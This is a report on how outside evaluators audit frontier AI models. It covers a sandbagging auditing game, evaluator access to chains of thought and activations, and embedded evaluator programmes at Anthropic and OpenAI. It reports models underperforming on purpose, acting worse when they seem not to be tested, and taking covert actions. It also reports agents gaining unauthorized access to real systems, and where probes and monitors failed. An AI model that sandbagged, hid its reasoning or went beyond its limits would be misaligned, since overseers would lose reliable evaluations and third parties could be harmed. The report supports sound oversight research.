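Most of the auditing experiments on language models included no sound models, so they could not count false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, worked with the research organization FAR.AI on an auditing game that included three sound models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the auditors got most of their verdicts wrong.

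### Two sandbaggers and three sound models

A red team trained two models to sandbag (underperform on purpose) by performing like a weaker model unless a secret trigger was present. It also prepared three benign models, and gave some of the five models odd habits unrelated to sandbagging. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging. It received the models, their results on tests of reasoning, programming, science, hacking and noughts and crosses, and a smaller trusted model as a reference.

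The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes to detect deception. It then spent another 80 hours in which it was allowed to train the models. The last two rows of the table show what it would have scored by giving every model the same verdict.

| Method | Sandbaggers caught | Benign models wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
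| The same, plus training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Flag every model | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Clear every model | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 |

At first, the team was more than 90% confident that each of the benign models was sandbagging. It put the chance at only 25% for one of the real sandbaggers, and recommended deploying only that model. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom point out that the team was testing a hypothesis fixed in advance, whereas the teams in Anthropic's 2025 game had to discover a hidden objective. The AISI game was therefore closer to verifying a developer's claim.

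Black-box methods failed on one sandbagger because it imitated the weaker model so closely that neither its answers nor any of the team's prompts revealed it. The probes, trained on activations from prompts in which a model played honest or dishonest characters, did better, giving high scores to a sandbagger called Cedar on several tests. But they missed the other one, Oak, and wrongly flagged a benign model, apparently because of a harmless habit. The red team had not been allowed to train its models against the probes, so a more determined opponent might have made them less accurate.

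Training gave the clearest signal of sandbagging. After training on a single correct answer from a test, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability on that test. Training on a task where a model was not sandbagging usually did not help with the tasks where it was. But the scores of benign models sometimes rose too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try training on the hacking test, where later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score a great deal.

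Taylor, Black and colleagues advise developers to use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities. This makes sense because the training improves the measurement even if nobody can tell whether the model was sandbagging. An outside evaluator could follow this advice only with permission to train the model. Taylor, Black and colleagues also call for longer-term research on better detection and on whether training still works against models that resist it.

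The researchers also tried SAEs after the game, when they knew the answers. They found that features related to errors, hedging and refusal were more active in the sandbaggers. Taylor and Bloom describe this work as quick and say it may have left too much room for personal interpretation.

One team and a handful of models are too few to give reliable error rates. The planted sandbagging may also have been unusually hard to spot, because the models were trained directly to underperform. A model that sandbagged without such training might have to reason about when to do so, and an auditor could then read that reasoning. In a practice game, the blue team easily caught a model that made obviously deliberate mistakes.

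### What evaluators received in early 2026

Evaluators of commercial models have usually had less access than the blue team, which could train its models and read their activations. One of the most useful things a developer can give these evaluators is the raw chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used such reasoning along with information from AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess how likely they were to start a "rogue deployment", in which copies of a model run outside the company's control. METR stated that, unless the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything else important to its conclusions.

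In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, its raw chain of thought, and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. OpenAI also updated its answers to METR's questionnaire from the earlier risk report. METR's list of what it received does not include activations. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication.

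Access can also differ between models in the same study. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. AISI had full chains of thought for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5, so even if GPT-5 and a Claude model had behaved equally well, AISI would have had less evidence about GPT-5's reasons.

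Some evaluators check a developer's argument instead of testing the model. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, using an unredacted copy and other materials. Such a review can expose weak reasoning, but it depends on the developer's evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR had to assume that the company was answering many questions in good faith, and acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the process.

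Evaluators can test some claims without relying on the developer's account or the model's internals. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes two three-week exercises in which people attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another did it at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, which would refute a claim that the monitors catch every misbehaving agent.

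An evaluator may also be unable to test the final system. AISI had examined GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), in OpenAI's own tests the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards). AISI was unable to run proper tests of that configuration. Access to activations would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI's claim was about whether the finished safeguards worked.

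### The case for access to activations

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI argued that black-box tests were no longer enough for one kind of claim. Apollo specializes in detecting deception by AI models. AVERI is an auditing organization that launched in January under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The argument in Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) concerns evaluation awareness, which could let a deceptive model behave well only during tests.

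Apollo had already met this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, according to an account by Anthropic that Ivanov quotes in a forum post. Apollo received one early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It gave the model's high level of evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

One of the two main pieces of evidence that Apollo and AVERI cite comes from Anthropic's own study of Claude Mythos Preview. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into text, Anthropic measured unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. An evaluator who only read the model's reasoning would have missed most of the suspected cases.

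It is less clear how many of those cases were real, because Apollo and AVERI give no false-alarm rate for the 6.5%. A similar analysis of another Claude model with NLAs falsely flagged about 4% of ordinary coding conversations. The methods and models differ, so the two figures can't simply be subtracted, but a false-alarm rate of even a few percent would account for much of the 6.5%.

Their other evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited o3's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule.

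| Change to the reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove thoughts about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert thoughts about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The starting rates differ, so the rows should be read separately. In both, o3 behaved worse when its reasoning did not mention a test. An evaluator who reported the 13.2% figure would have reported little more than half the rate of covert actions that o3 showed once mentions of a test were removed. This is stronger evidence than the Mythos figures because it shows an effect on behaviour and does not depend on interpreting activations. But it supports a different kind of access, since the researchers needed to read and edit the model's chain of thought but did not need to see its activations.

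Raw reasoning does not always settle the question either. OpenAI found that after a long period of training, some models wrote elaborate thoughts about what a test might reward, which made it hard to answer even simple questions, such as whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. A model might also recognize a test but misjudge which behaviour the test rewards.

Apollo and AVERI ask developers to give outside evaluators:

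- raw chains of thought, permission to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards;
- activations, especially where an evaluator can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness;
- a way to steer the model away from recognizing tests, if the developer uses one itself;
- any other access that the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless it can show that outsiders don't need it.

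Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to suppress their awareness of being tested, and found that some kinds of bad behaviour increased. An outside evaluator cannot repeat such an experiment through an ordinary chat interface. If a developer relies on one in its safety case, evaluators need the same access as the developer to find out whether the result is wrong. Giving them that access is therefore easy to defend, even for somebody who doubts that the tools are reliable.

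Apollo and AVERI also argue that training can hide a bad motive from a model's outputs more easily than from its activations. That may be true in general, but the AISI game gives some reason for caution, because the probes missed Oak even though nobody had trained Oak to evade them.

### Access levels and legal terms

Developers and evaluators have often used words such as "deep access" without agreeing on what they mean. In January 2026, researchers proposed a scheme with three levels for outside tests of dangerous abilities:

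| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

The scheme treats access to the model, information about it, and the time available as separate factors, which is useful because an evaluator can have a lot of one and little of another. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it had more than the first level requires, but the materials it listed did not include the internals that define the third level. Full white-box access also covers gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output, and logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token.

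European rules leave unclear how much access outside evaluators should get. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. According to Apollo Research, the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations that guard against deception by the model. The Code says that a developer's in-house evaluators should have adequate access, including chains of thought and, where appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Apollo and AVERI want official guidelines to define state-of-the-art access for outside evaluators. Until that happens, outside auditors will probably have to negotiate with developers for access to activations.

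Developers have reasons to be careful about working with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. A third party might leak this information, and supporting outside evaluators also takes staff time. In two security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but evaluators who hold frontier developers' secrets would be obvious targets.

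These concerns affect how evaluators get access more than whether they should have it. Developers can let evaluators work in an isolated environment on company computers, as Apollo and AVERI suggest, so that model weights and activations stay there. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) also considers cryptography and special hardware. It argues that evaluators need privacy too, because a developer that can see the test questions could prepare its model for them. MINT describes evaluations by Google DeepMind and the industry group MLCommons in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

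### METR's work at Anthropic

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that risks from frontier models depend partly on how developers use them internally, and that evaluators cannot see this use by testing a finished model from outside. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

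Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators usually received a model shortly before its release. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version could not have caught the attack.

Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

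Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them. Syzov (2026), reporting in Ukrainian for InternetUA, quotes Anthropic's examples, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Neither news report mentions activations. Anthropic's own teams use activations to audit models, so METR may well have access to them. But describing what METR found in them might reveal details of a model's architecture, which Anthropic could then ask METR to remove.

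METR next published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report using only that document. They had taken on the work before the October agreement, so Anthropic could still veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. They call the review relatively lightweight. They could check whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete.

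Two METR publications of 5 November relied on much more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

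The same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

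Outsiders can now see that independent reviewers with inside access partly disagreed with the company, but cannot check most of the reasons. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain about it, so another expert with the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

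On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of much of these assessors' work. The account below draws on that description and the assessors' own statements.

| Assessor | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
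| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and alignment | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples from checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents |

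The descriptions for Apollo, METR and Transluce do not mention activations. Apollo also gets "tools" for independent testing, which could include some way to read activations. Assessors can ask for more than they are given. Only Goodfire's agreement clearly centres on interpretability.

Goodfire's work also looks the least like an audit. Goodfire will use its own platform to study OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may find real problems worth fixing, but it sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in showing that they work. Its results would be more convincing if it also reported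 its false alarms and compared its methods with black-box ones.

Apollo's assessment is designed more like verification. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the safety claims that developers make. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four such claims about "subversion", which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors:

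1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect any reasoning about it.

The third claim is hard to establish because it covers every internal use of a model. An evaluator could test the fourth better by inserting known examples of subversive reasoning into ordinary records, then counting how many examples the monitors catch and how many ordinary records they wrongly flag. Activations could help because monitors that read only the chain of thought would miss reasoning that the model does not write down.

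According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what they learn from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so and explain how this limits their conclusions.

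Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and it covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Transluce controls what its report says, subject to redactions of non-public information, and the unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seriously limits what the public can learn, because a main reason to embed evaluators is to examine models before anyone outside the company can use them.

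Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from other researchers, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others.

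OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more people. In September it had published its own principles for outside assessment. One of these gives developers time to fix problems before evaluators publish (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Anthropic also acknowledged the lack of standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Without standards, each company can still set most of the terms on which others examine it.

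### What changed evaluators' conclusions

By early December 2026, no outside evaluator appears to have published a case in which activations changed its verdict on a frontier model. Anthropic's redactions make it hard to rule out that this happened during METR's work. The four OpenAI assessments had barely begun, and no findings from them seem to have been published.

However, outside scrutiny had changed what the public knew about frontier models, mostly through records of what the models did. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained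 a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The original search had failed because it left out some of the relevant records, not because anybody misread a model's internals. No interpretability tool can find an incident in a transcript it isn't applied to.

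AISI found another case by running a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while the model had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organizations. The model's internals might help explain why this happened, but its actions in those nine runs were enough to refute any claim that it always stayed within its limits.

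Activations may be most useful for explaining such incidents. In July, METR proposed how independent researchers could investigate them, including which questions to answer, what access they might need and how to share the results. An investigator who already knows what a model did could use its activations to compare possible causes, then test the most likely one by changing the prompt or the activations and running the model again.

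Transluce's pilot may provide some of the first public evidence about how much access such work needs. It began in early December and will last six weeks. Transluce has promised to report what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.
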